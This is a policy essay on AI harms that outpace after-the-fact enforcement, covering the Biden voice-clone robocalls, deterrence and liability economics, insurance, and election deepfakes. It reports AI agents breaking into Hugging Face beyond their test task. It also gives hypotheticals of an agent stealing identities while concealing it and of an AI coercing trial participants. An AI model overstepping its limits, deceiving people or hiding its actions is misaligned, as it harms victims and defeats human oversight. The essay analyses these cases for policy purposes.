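# When AI harms land faster than after-the-fact enforcement can respond

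## What enforcement after the fact is meant to do

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The calls went out over about an hour, ending at 7:12 p.m. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined the political consultant behind them $6 million, but its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) came eight months later.

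AI policy repeatedly has to deal with harms that AI helps someone complete before any authority can react. Lawmakers have two broad ways of addressing them. An *ex ante control* (Latin for "from before") is a rule or safeguard that applies before harm occurs, such as a required test, a licence, an access limit or an automatic halt. *Ex post enforcement* ("from after") is what authorities and victims do after a harmful act, such as investigating, suing, prosecuting, fining or claiming damages. Stopping an act in progress is only one purpose of enforcement, so ex post enforcement can still be useful against harms as fast as the robocall.

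The two approaches also overlap. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, classes licensing and pre-release testing as preventive, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as responsive. It counts tort liability, under which victims sue for compensation, as both, because it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful beforehand. A licence requirement has little effect unless somebody penalises firms that operate without one, so most ex ante controls also rely on some ex post enforcement.

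Ex ante controls and ex post enforcement burden different people. Ex ante controls require someone to predict the harm, and with a technology as general as AI, a rule based on that prediction can easily restrict a good deal of harmless use. Developers pay for compliance first and usually pass the cost on to customers. Ex post enforcement lets a legal system learn from what actually went wrong, but victims bear the harm first. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that some victims cannot afford a lawyer, and others have each lost too little to make a case worthwhile.

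Timing is only part of choosing an enforcement method, since a fine and a court order issued on the same day can have quite different effects. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), the legal economist Steven Shavell sorted methods by when they act, who acts, and the type of sanction, and concluded that different harms call for different methods.

### The steps between an act and a penalty

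Before a penalty takes effect, someone has to detect the act, attribute it to a person or firm, gather evidence, bring a charge or complaint, and win a decision. The decision then has to survive any appeal, and someone has to collect the money.

Detection can be slow because people may not realize for days that they have been defrauded, and an intruder's activity on a computer network at first looks much like that of ordinary users.

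Attribution means tracing an act to someone a court can name. In the robocall case, investigators started with the company that had put the calls onto the phone network. They traced the calls to a second company that had sent them to the first, then to a third that had used the second's equipment, and finally to the third company's client, the consultant. They relied on subpoenas, which are legal demands for records, and the case was easy because every company in the chain was in the United States and answered. When the trail leads abroad, investigators usually have to ask another government for help, which can take months and may produce nothing. Curl and Rozenshtein write that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within reach of the courts, and that many of the actors behind AI harms are foreign, anonymous or not people at all.

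Private companies often hold the evidence. In July 2026 a group of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing internally, so the record of the attack was split between the two companies' logs. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. An outside investigator in such a case has only what the companies choose to publish, and needs a legal order to get the rest.

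Once someone is charged, much of the delay is deliberate. Due process, the procedures that protect people against wrongful punishment, gives the accused notice of the case and time to answer it. The FCC proposed its robocall fine in May 2024 and could impose it only after the consultant had a chance to respond. It also had to show that the caller had faked the caller ID knowingly and with intent to defraud or cause harm. In a separate criminal case, a jury acquitted the consultant on every count in June 2025, although the FCC had imposed a large fine based on the same facts.

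Appeals can add years to a case. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a dispute that began in 2018, when news reports revealed abuses of customers' location data that mobile carriers had supplied to other companies. The FCC fined the carriers in 2024. AT&T paid its fine of about $57 million and appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, eight years after the reports.

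That ruling also shows how weak the last step, collection, can be. The Court upheld the FCC's procedure because the fines are not binding. A person who receives one can decline to pay, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury from scratch. Until it wins, the fine accrues no interest and the law imposes no penalty for not paying. The robocall consultant said he would not pay, as Ramer (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*. The carrier that transmitted the calls, which had a business to protect, settled for $1 million.

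### Four ways to measure time

Enforcement can be "too slow" in several ways, so it helps to measure four periods, each starting when the harmful act starts. The *harm window* runs until most of the damage has happened. *Detection time* runs until someone able to respond notices the act, *interruption time* until someone stops it, and *sanction time* until an authority imposes a penalty or binding order.

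An invented case shows how long after the harm enforcement can come. At 9:00 on a Monday, a fraudster starts making automated calls to customers of a regional bank. A clone of the branch manager's voice urges them to move their savings to a "safe" account. By 11:00, customers have sent 80 percent of the total they will send. The bank's fraud team notices at 13:00, and the phone company cuts off the calls at 17:00. A court fines the fraudster fourteen months later.

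| Measure | What ends it | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm window | Most of the money has gone | 2 hours |
| Detection time | The fraud team notices | 4 hours |
| Interruption time | The phone company cuts off the calls | 8 hours |
| Sanction time | A court imposes a fine | 14 months |

The phone company could save at most the last fifth of the money, and probably less. If the bank had noticed at 9:30 and the calls had stopped at 10:00, most customters might have kept their savings. A faster court would have saved them nothing that Monday, even if it had taken two months instead of fourteen. Whether an interruption is fast or slow depends on the length of the harm window. If the fraudster had spread the same calls over six weeks, an interruption time of eight hours would have been excellent.

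Real cases are harder to measure. When someone stops an act early, one can only estimate how long the harm window would otherwise have been. Sanction time depends on which date one counts in cases like the FCC's, where a regulator can announce a fine years before anyone legally owes it. Compensation also has a deadline that none of the four measures captures. On Monday evening, the bank may still be able to freeze and return transfers that will be unrecoverable by Friday.

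### Deterrence, interruption and repair

Enforcement has three purposes. *Deterrence* prevents an act because the actor expects to be punished for it. *Interruption* stops an act while it is under way, or blocks the next one in a series. *Repair* undoes the damage or compensates the people who suffered it.

Only interruption has to happen while the harm is still under way. Most burglaries, assaults and frauds are over before the police arrive, and this was true long before computers. Laws against burglary still deter some would-be burglars, who fear arrest, and help some victims get their property or its value back. Deterrence depends on how likely people think it is, before they act, that they will be caught and penalized, so a penalty can deter only if people expect it, whether it comes quickly or slowly.

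Curl and Rozenshtein write that fast-moving harms may call for ex ante intervention "if ex post remedies arrive too late to matter". The case for intervention depends largely on that condition, because a remedy that comes too late to stop an act can still compensate the people harmed or deter others from doing the same.

The robocall case shows how uneven the results can be. Nobody interrupted the calls. A federal court later awarded damages to three voters, according to the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation that was among the plaintiffs, but no court could give a primary vote back to anyone who had stayed at home because of the message. The same judgment permanently barred the consultant from running another such campaign in any US election. The order came too late to stop the calls of 21 January, but it came before any later campaign he might have planned. When harms recur, a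 late interruption like this may be worth more than the damages.

Late enforcement therefore fails completely only when three conditions hold together: the actor is indifferent to punishment or out of its reach, the act finishes before anyone can stop it and there is no repeat to prevent, and nobody can undo or compensate for the damage. Many fast harms meet only one or two of these conditions.

This test shows whether late enforcement has any effect, but not whether it has enough. A threat that deters half of all potential attackers leaves the other half, which is far too many if each attack could kill thousands of people. The judgement also has to account for the size of the harm, which the time measures don't measure.

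### What AI changes

All of the reasoning so far also applies outside AI. AI changes the quantities that go into it and, in one respect, the kind of actor involved.

The obvious change is speed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as operating "at machine speed". Software has done that for decades, but the planning now happens at that speed too. When one route fails, an agent can choose another without waiting for a person to decide. This shortens the harm window and so makes interruption harder, but it leaves deterrence and repair largely unchanged.

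The number of attempts also rises. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that most of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took failed, but that together the actions gradually opened a way in. Each failure takes a human intruder time and effort, which limits how many attempts a person can make. An agent can make thousands, and each one adds to the records that defenders must read to find the few that worked.

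Each attempt is also cheap. The fake Biden recording cost $150, or about 1.6 cents for each of the 9,581 calls, before dialling charges. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that AI has sharply cut the cost of political deception, while the cost of tracing and correcting it may not fall as fast. That is plausible for courts and election offices but less clear for technical investigation, where AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs, and reported finishing in hours what would usually take days. But it had to switch to a model it could run itself, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack records. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

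Attribution depends heavily on where the AI was running. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and it typically runs on computers under its developer's control, where the developer can keep logs. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer seeing anything. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible or which of these situations applied. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. If the agents had been running on a private copy of a model's weights, no developer would have had logs to check, and Hugging Face might still not know which model was responsible.

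AI agents can also do things that no human ordered. OpenAI describes what its models did as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. Many laws require a guilty state of mind, as the caller ID statute in the robocall case does. If an agent faked a caller ID on its own initiative, there might be nobody with the intent the statute requires. The law could still penalize the company that ran the agent, but the penalty would be for poor supervision. It could deter the company only if the law had made reasonably clear beforehand what good supervision was.

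## When the threat of later punishment prevents harm, and when it fails

Economists often treat a penalty as a price that an offender might have to pay. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

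An offence is then a gamble in which the offender always gets the gain and is punished with probability p. Its expected value is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For a *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about the average outcome, the gamble is worth taking whenever Y is larger than p times f.

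This formula has no term for delay, but ordinary discounting can supply one, since a cost due in five years weighs less than the same cost due today. A threat then deters an act if

g < p · S · e^(−rT)

where g is the gain, S is the size of the penalty, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the sanction time in years.

Suppose a firm could gain $1 million by breaking a rule. It faces a 20 percent chance of a $10 million penalty five years later, and it discounts future losses at 5 percent a year. The expected penalty is about $1.57 million in today's money, so the firm complies. If the chance of a penalty falls to 10 percent, the expected penalty falls to $0.78 million and the firm breaks the rule.

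Five years of delay reduced the threat by about 22 percent, while halving the chance of paying the penalty reduced it by 50 percent. With the original 20 percent chance, the firm would go ahead only if the delay reached almost 14 years. The formula doesn't include the harm window, so a harm that is over in an hour is as easy to deter as one that takes a year, provided that the gain, the penalty and the chance of paying it are the same.

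Lawmakers could cancel the effect of delay by charging interest on fines from the day of the act. At 5 percent, a $10 million fine would grow to about $12.8 million after five years, which is worth $10 million on the day of the act when discounted at the same rate. The FCC's fines do not grow this way.

Delay weakens the threat more when the offender may not be around to pay. If the firm in the example has a 20 percent chance each year of going out of business, it has about a one-in-three chance of surviving until year five, and the threat shrinks to roughly $0.51 million. A company set up for a single scam is an extreme case. Delay can also lower p, because companies delete logs and fraudsters move money abroad while a case drags on.

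### Certainty, severity and speed

For a risk-neutral offender, raising the chance of punishment by 10 percent should deter as much as raising its severity by 10 percent. Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment. Becker cited early statistical work on seven felonies across US states that usually found this stronger response, and inferred that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced.

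Later research supports the ranking. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment itself. The summary is based on a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin.

The speed of punishment has received less study. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. Certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending, and certainty was by far the more robust predictor. Swiftness, which criminologists call "celerity", did not predict offending. Severity had less influence on students who were more focused on the present. The consequences of a conviction outside the legal system deterred the students at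 least as much as the legal ones. This may partly explain why certainty matters so much, since a convicted person can lose a job or reputation even if the sentence is light.

The evidence from crime records is more mixed. Nick Cowen of the University of Lincoln and co-authors compared theft, burglary and violence across 41 police areas in England and Wales. They found that police detection reduced burglary and theft, while more severe punishment reduced only burglary. Neither reduced violence on any measure they used. Speed also had a significant effect on theft.

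Delay may not always make a punishment feel lighter. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, suggest that people may prefer to get a sanction over with, in which case the wait makes the punishment worse. This makes more sense for prison than for a fine, which anyone would rather pay later.

These studies are about students, thieves and burglars, so they are weak evidence about AI developers or foreign hackers. Certainty probably still matters more than speed for these groups, because that also follows from the arithmetic whenever the chance of a penalty is low. Suppose an anonymous attacker abroad has a 1 percent chance of ever paying the $10 million. With a five-year delay, the threat is worth about $78,000. A same-day ruling would raise that only to $100,000, and better attribution would raise it much more.

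### Choosing between liability and regulation

Even where the threat of liability has some effect, regulation may work better. Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator would, since they can choose the cheapest precautions themselves. This is fairly true of frontier AI developers, although they may still not understand the risks well enough. Liability also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts spend time only on cases in which something has gone wrong, while safety inspectors have to visit careful firms too.

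The other two factors favour regulation for many AI harms, because a developer may be too poor to pay for a disaster and may never be sued. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. A victim who does find out still has to connect the developer's decisions to the model's behaviour and that behaviour to the loss, often with several other companies in between.

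Speed can weaken liability through Shavell's factors, though it isn't one of them. An automated attack that hits thousands of people in an afternoon can do more damage than the attacker could repay, and each victim may have lost too little to sue. Shavell thought society should use both liability and regulation for many activities.

### Firms that cannot pay

Raising the chance of punishment is expensive because it requires funding investigators and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few and fine them enormous sums. A 0.2 percent chance of a $1 billion fine deters as well as a 20 percent chance of a $10 million fine, as long as the offender has $1 billion.

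*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines offenders who are *judgment-proof*, meaning they can't pay for the harm they cause. The threat of liability therefore doesn't fully deter them.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets could spend $20 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The precaution is worth 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million, to society, so the developer ought to pay for it. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so the precaution is worth only $5 million to the developer, and it won't spend the $20 million. It would need $40 billion of assets before the precaution paid for itself. Faster enforcement wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that a court would certainly and immediately hold the developer liable.

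Deterrence depends partly on the liability rule. Under *strict liability* a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a firm near insolvency better incentives. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The safer release carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable one a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer has no reason to prefer the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the safer release improves its odds of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care and owes nothing.

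This is only limited help, because escaping liability is worth no more to the firm than the assets it would otherwise lose. Ramakrishnan illustrates the limit with a second example, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The last column below multiplies the developer's assets by the chance of catastrophe.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payment if a court would hold the firm liable |
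|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m |

Society would want the comprehensive regime, which is cheap beside $200 billion. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic regime, for a total expected cost of $60 million. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer adopts it, because paying $50 million and owing nothing beats $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer goes back to the basic one, because $60 million is far less than the $200 million the comprehensive regime would cost. So a negligence rule can get this developer to adopt the advanced regime, but no standard of care a court could set would get it to adopt the comprehensive one.

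Insolvency also makes slow enforcement more dangerous. A firm that has already caused a harm it can't pay for has little more to lose while the lawsuit runs. Ramakrishnan warns that it might "gamble for resurrection", taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. The discounting formula doesn't account for this. If the sanction time is five years, a nearly bankrupt developer can spend those years hardly restrained by liability, and might well race to build something more powerful.

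### Harms that nobody can undo

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a separate reason for acting early in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government deciding whether to develop wild land can still build later if it waits, but it can't restore the land once it has built. If it expects to learn more about the land's value in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*, even if the government is risk-neutral.

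The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication brings society $100 million if the model turns out to be safe, which has a 90 percent chance, and costs $800 million if it turns out to be dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of $90 million minus $80 million, or $10 million. Suppose also that a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would cut the benefit to $80 million. Waiting is worth 90 percent of $80 million, or $72 million, because the weights would be published only if the model proved safe.

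If the developer instead kept the model on its own computers, it could withdraw a dangerous one early. If that limited the damage to $50 million, releasing now would be worth $85 million, and waiting a year would be a mistake. The model is equally likely to be dangerous in both cases, but here the developer can interrupt the harm.

Waiting has value only if people use the time to learn something, such as by testing the model. Otherwise it just postpones the benefit. Some dangers may show up only in real use, which favours a small, reversible release over a long wait.

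A penalty can still deter irreversible harm. A developer that expected to pay the full $800 million would have reason to wait, unless a rival was about to take its customers. But irreversible harm can't be interrupted, and most kinds of repair are impossible, so deterrence has to work almost every time.

### Deterring the developer instead of the agent

An AI agent owns nothing a court could seize, and nobody can send it to prison. A penalty influences its choices only if its goals give the penalty some weight. A developer could build an agent that minds being deleted and then threaten to delete it, but there are good safety reasons not to give agents such goals. For most agents S is therefore close to zero, so the likelihood and speed of punishment hardly matter.

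The developer can respond to a penalty as any other person or company would. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that people's choices shape an AI system at every stage. People decide what the system will optimise for, select the training data, and choose the safeguards and the users. Courts can trace those decisions and divide responsibility among the people who made them.

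Ramakrishnan likewise thinks that courts should ask whether the developer was careless, not whether the model was. He imagines a user who reveals suicidal thoughts to one of a company's models and a week later gets dangerous information from another. The second model had no information about the first conversation, so it is hard to call that model careless, but the company could have passed the warning on.

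A bill in Rhode Island, SB 358, would make liability stricter for AI developers. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who helped design the bill, describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal identities through fake emails and hides what it is doing. Under current law, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take some specific precaution. The bill would make the developer liable if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

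Tracing an agent's behaviour to human choices doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted it, and Hilbert accepts that unpredictability weakens responsibility. But the threat of punishment can still deter a developer that can't predict the exact failure, as long as there is something the developer can change in response. It can nearly always test more, restrict what an agent can reach, or release later.

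### Tort law as centrepiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a useful but secondary way to govern frontier AI. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulation exists and to support it afterwards, for instance by encouraging companies to do more than the rules require.

Part of their case is that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. They also argue that several years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment, and that most claims settle, so judges get few chances to explain what a careful AI developer should do. In their view, slow litigation also has an upside, because the prospect of being stuck in it can make companies more careful.

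They also worry about a form of the *winner's curse*, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its dangers. A larger penalty does little to deter a company that wrongly believes its chance of causing harm is near zero.

Weil (2024) replied three months later in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He argues that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Strict liability would make them pay, so they would look for the cheapest ways to reduce the risk, including ways no regulator has thought of. He accepts that courts may create new rules too slowly, so he wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. A company that knows the rule can respond to it long before anyone wins a case. He has since argued that liability also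 has a political advantage, because people can adopt it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

Some harms would be too large to pay for. To deter them, Weil would award *punitive damages*, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident showed that a much larger one was possible. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which has an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million, so the company would pay for the risk even though the catastrophe never happened.

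The obvious difficulty is that a jury has to put a number on something that didn't happen. Weil answers that a regulator has to make a similar estimate earlier, before any system has failed, and that seems right. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are wary of awards that are many times the victim's loss, such as the 200-fold multiple here.

The $2 billion award matches the risk only if every such use of the system ends in a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. The developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion of assets, couldn't pay that either.

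Fast, very large harms are the hardest case for this scheme. Weil acknowledges that it works badly if warning shots are unlikely, because companies would then expect never to pay. It also works badly if the measures that prevent small accidents don't prevent large ones. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that at least some warnings do come. But an agent capable of causing a catastrophe within hours might give no usable warning, or the catastrophe might come before the first lawsuit ends. Tort law also can't easily reach foreign developers or put a price on election interference.

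The gap-filling view also has a weakness, because ordinary damages are least effective against a single fast catastrophe. The largest risks therefore stay mostly uncovered until a legislature passes the regulation that van der Merwe and colleagues prefer.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. Weil expects courts to ask whether the developer used standard safety methods, but not whether anyone should have built the system. Similarly, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Ramakrishnan cites a 1951 English case in which a judge wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. On his reading, a court could find that releasing a model was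 careless in itself, even if nobody knew how to make it safer.

Ramakrishnan's larger worry, which applies to both rules, is that liability gives companies a reason not to test their models for dangers. Testing creates records of what a company knew, and victims' lawyers can use those records to seek punitive damages. This matters a lot for fast harms, because a test before release may be the only chance to notice the danger. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to hire independent evaluators, and make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. A director's savings wouldn't compensate many victims, but the prospect of losing those savings might motivate a director who could otherwise walk away from a bankrupt company.

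Even with such changes, he concludes that frontier AI needs rules that apply before harm occurs. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he had still suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

### Insurance as a check before release

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find affordable insurance or raise enough capital to insure itself couldn't deploy the model. The insurer would have its own money at stake and might be more cautious than the developer.

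In the earlier example, a full $100 billion policy would in principle solve the problem. The $20 million precaution lowers the insurer's expected loss by $50 million, so the insurer can offer a discount large enough to make the precaution worth buying, provided it can check that the developer took the precaution. But if the insurer caps its cover at $30 billion, the precaution lowers its expected loss by only $15 million, and no discount based on that saving would cover the precaution's cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually insist on a cap, and that they may be unable to insure unprecedented catastrophes whose size nobody can estimate.

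Insurance can also increase harm, because a company that has passed its losses on to an insurer has less reason to be careful. Economists call this *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Insurers have sometimes audited their customers, paid for safety research and refused to cover reckless companies. At other times they have underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

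Trout finds the most room for improvement where firms are judgment-proof, overconfident or racing each other, and where the victims are outsiders rather than customers who could take their business elsewhere. Catastrophic AI accidents fit that description well. But he doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance on its own, so he proposes a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. The insurer would be a specialist, ideally a *mutual*, which its policyholders own. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with a pure *captive*, an insurer that it owns itself, which would presumably give the developer little outside scrutiny.

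The great advantage of insurance against fast harms is that the insurer sets its price and conditions before release, so it doesn't matter whether the later accident takes an hour or a year. Its weakness is that insurers can't price AI catastrophes from experience, as car insurers do with thousands of ordinary crashes, and would have to rely on tests, models and near misses instead.

For the largest losses, governments may have to stand behind the insurers. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that states often do this for risks such as nuclear accidents, and that AI harms that cross borders raise further problems because countries differ in their compensation standards and in what their courts can handle. State backing helps compensate victims, but it can weaken deterrence because the developer no longer bears the worst losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example,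 US nuclear operators must buy insurance up to a limit, and the public carries most of the risk beyond it. Weil rejects this arrangement as a model for AI because of its effect on deterrence. He argues that with nuclear power, regulators at least know which rules make a plant safe.

If a developer must insure a model before releasing it and no insurer will cover it, the effect is much the same as if a regulator had refused a licence. Weil acknowledges that compulsory insurance is partly an ex ante control.

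## Fake recordings released just before a vote

Neither damages nor insurance can undo an election loss. Voters who learn after the polls close that a recording was fake can't change their votes, so a late correction affects the result only if the country votes again.

Courts rarely order a new election. In February 2020 Malawi's High Court upheld its decision to annul the presidential election of May 2019. Baulch and Resnick (2020) noted that Malawi was the second African country whose courts had annulled a presidential vote, after Kenya in 2017. The declared winner had already governed for more than eight months, and the court allowed another 150 days for the new election.

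Judges have good reasons to hesitate before annulling an election. In its January 2025 *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts*, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes annulment as a judge overruling the opinion the people have expressed. Disinformation makes the decision harder because nobody can count the votes that a fake recording changed, whereas a court can compare the number of stuffed ballots, say 5,000, with the winner's margin. *Annulling Election Results*, by IFES, an organisation that helps countries run elections, acknowledges that the effects of disinformation may be hard to quantify.

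The harm window for a fake recording runs until people vote. The New Hampshire robocalls went out in about an hour, but the harm would come two days later, when people voted or stayed at home. After the calls ended, officials could still prevent harm by telling voters the truth. A forger can leave them less time by waiting, but a fake released an hour before the polls close will reach few people who haven't voted, so the last two or three days before a vote are probably the most dangerous. Early voting lengthens this period because people usually can't take back a ballot they have already posted.

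### Four elections

Slovakia elected a new parliament on Saturday 30 September 2023. About two days earlier, a recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly called it a fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that someone had made it with AI. But Slovakia bans campaigning and media coverage of the campaign for 48 hours before a vote. The ban is an ex ante control meant to protect voters from last-minute claims, but here it made the rebuttal harder to spread. Facebook's rules on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Progressive Slovakia came second with about 18 percent, behind Robert Fico's party Smer with about 23 percent. No authority is publicly known to have punished anyone for the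 recording.

New Hampshire officials warned voters about the calls before the primary, but the penalties came months later. On 22 January 2024, the day after the calls and the day before the primary, the state's attorney general announced an investigation and told voters to disregard the message. On 6 February the attorney general said investigators had traced the calls to a company in Texas. On 23 May the state charged the consultant with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and the FCC proposed its fine. The carrier settled on 21 August, and the FCC imposed the fine on 26 September.

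The consultant was acquitted in the criminal case on 13 June 2025, almost 17 months after the calls. The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. The consultant testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. Nobody disputes that AI was used, since the man who made the recording described cloning Biden's voice with a commercial tool.

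Romania is the only one of the four countries where a court ordered a new vote. The dates come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). Georgescu, an independent who had not done well in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 percent. On 28 November the country's defence council reported signs of cyberattacks and said that one candidate had received massive exposure on TikTok, in videos that didn't identify him as a candidate. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified the intelligence files. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election.

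Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the Romanian ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history. Austria's Constitutional Court had ordered a new presidential run-off in 2016, but it did so because of how officials had handled postal ballots, whereas the Romanian judges acted on what voters had seen online.

AI's role in the Romanian case is unclear. Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025) summarises the ruling, in which the judges cited the "non-transparent" use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. But the specific faults in that summary are unlabelled campaign material, favourable treatment by social media algorithms, and a candidate who had declared a campaign budget of zero, with no mention of a fake recording. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's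 interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to post comments promoting Georgescu and a political party. Simple scripts can run accounts like these. Romania is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it is good evidence about how fast institutions can react to online manipulation.

Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the accusations were unsubstantiated. The court rejected the case in February 2025 without ruling on that claim, because the right to free elections he relied on covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. The Venice Commission didn't examine the Romanian facts either, but Romania Insider, in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, judged that the annulment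 ruling breached most of the principles the commission had set out. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the new election, and in May 2025 Romanians elected Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

The European Union's case against TikTok has moved much more slowly. On 5 December 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered TikTok to preserve data about election risks. Twelve days later it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case concerns both manipulation of the system that recommends videos and TikTok's policies on political advertising. The law sets no deadline for finishing such a case.

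In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting data, and the Romanian member of the European Parliament Dan Barna complained that Europe needed "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings". A spokesperson called TikTok "extremely cooperative" a week later, as Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026) reported. On 8 October 2026, almost 22 months after the case opened, the Commission was still requesting evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. (The Commission's demand in November 2026 that TikTok change its feed, which Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) covers, is a different matter.)

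*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) described the EU's law as combining a slow analysis of risks with a fast, hurried response when a crisis breaks out. A fine could still deter TikTok and its competitors from neglecting later elections, but it would come too late to affect the 2024 Romanian vote or its rerun.

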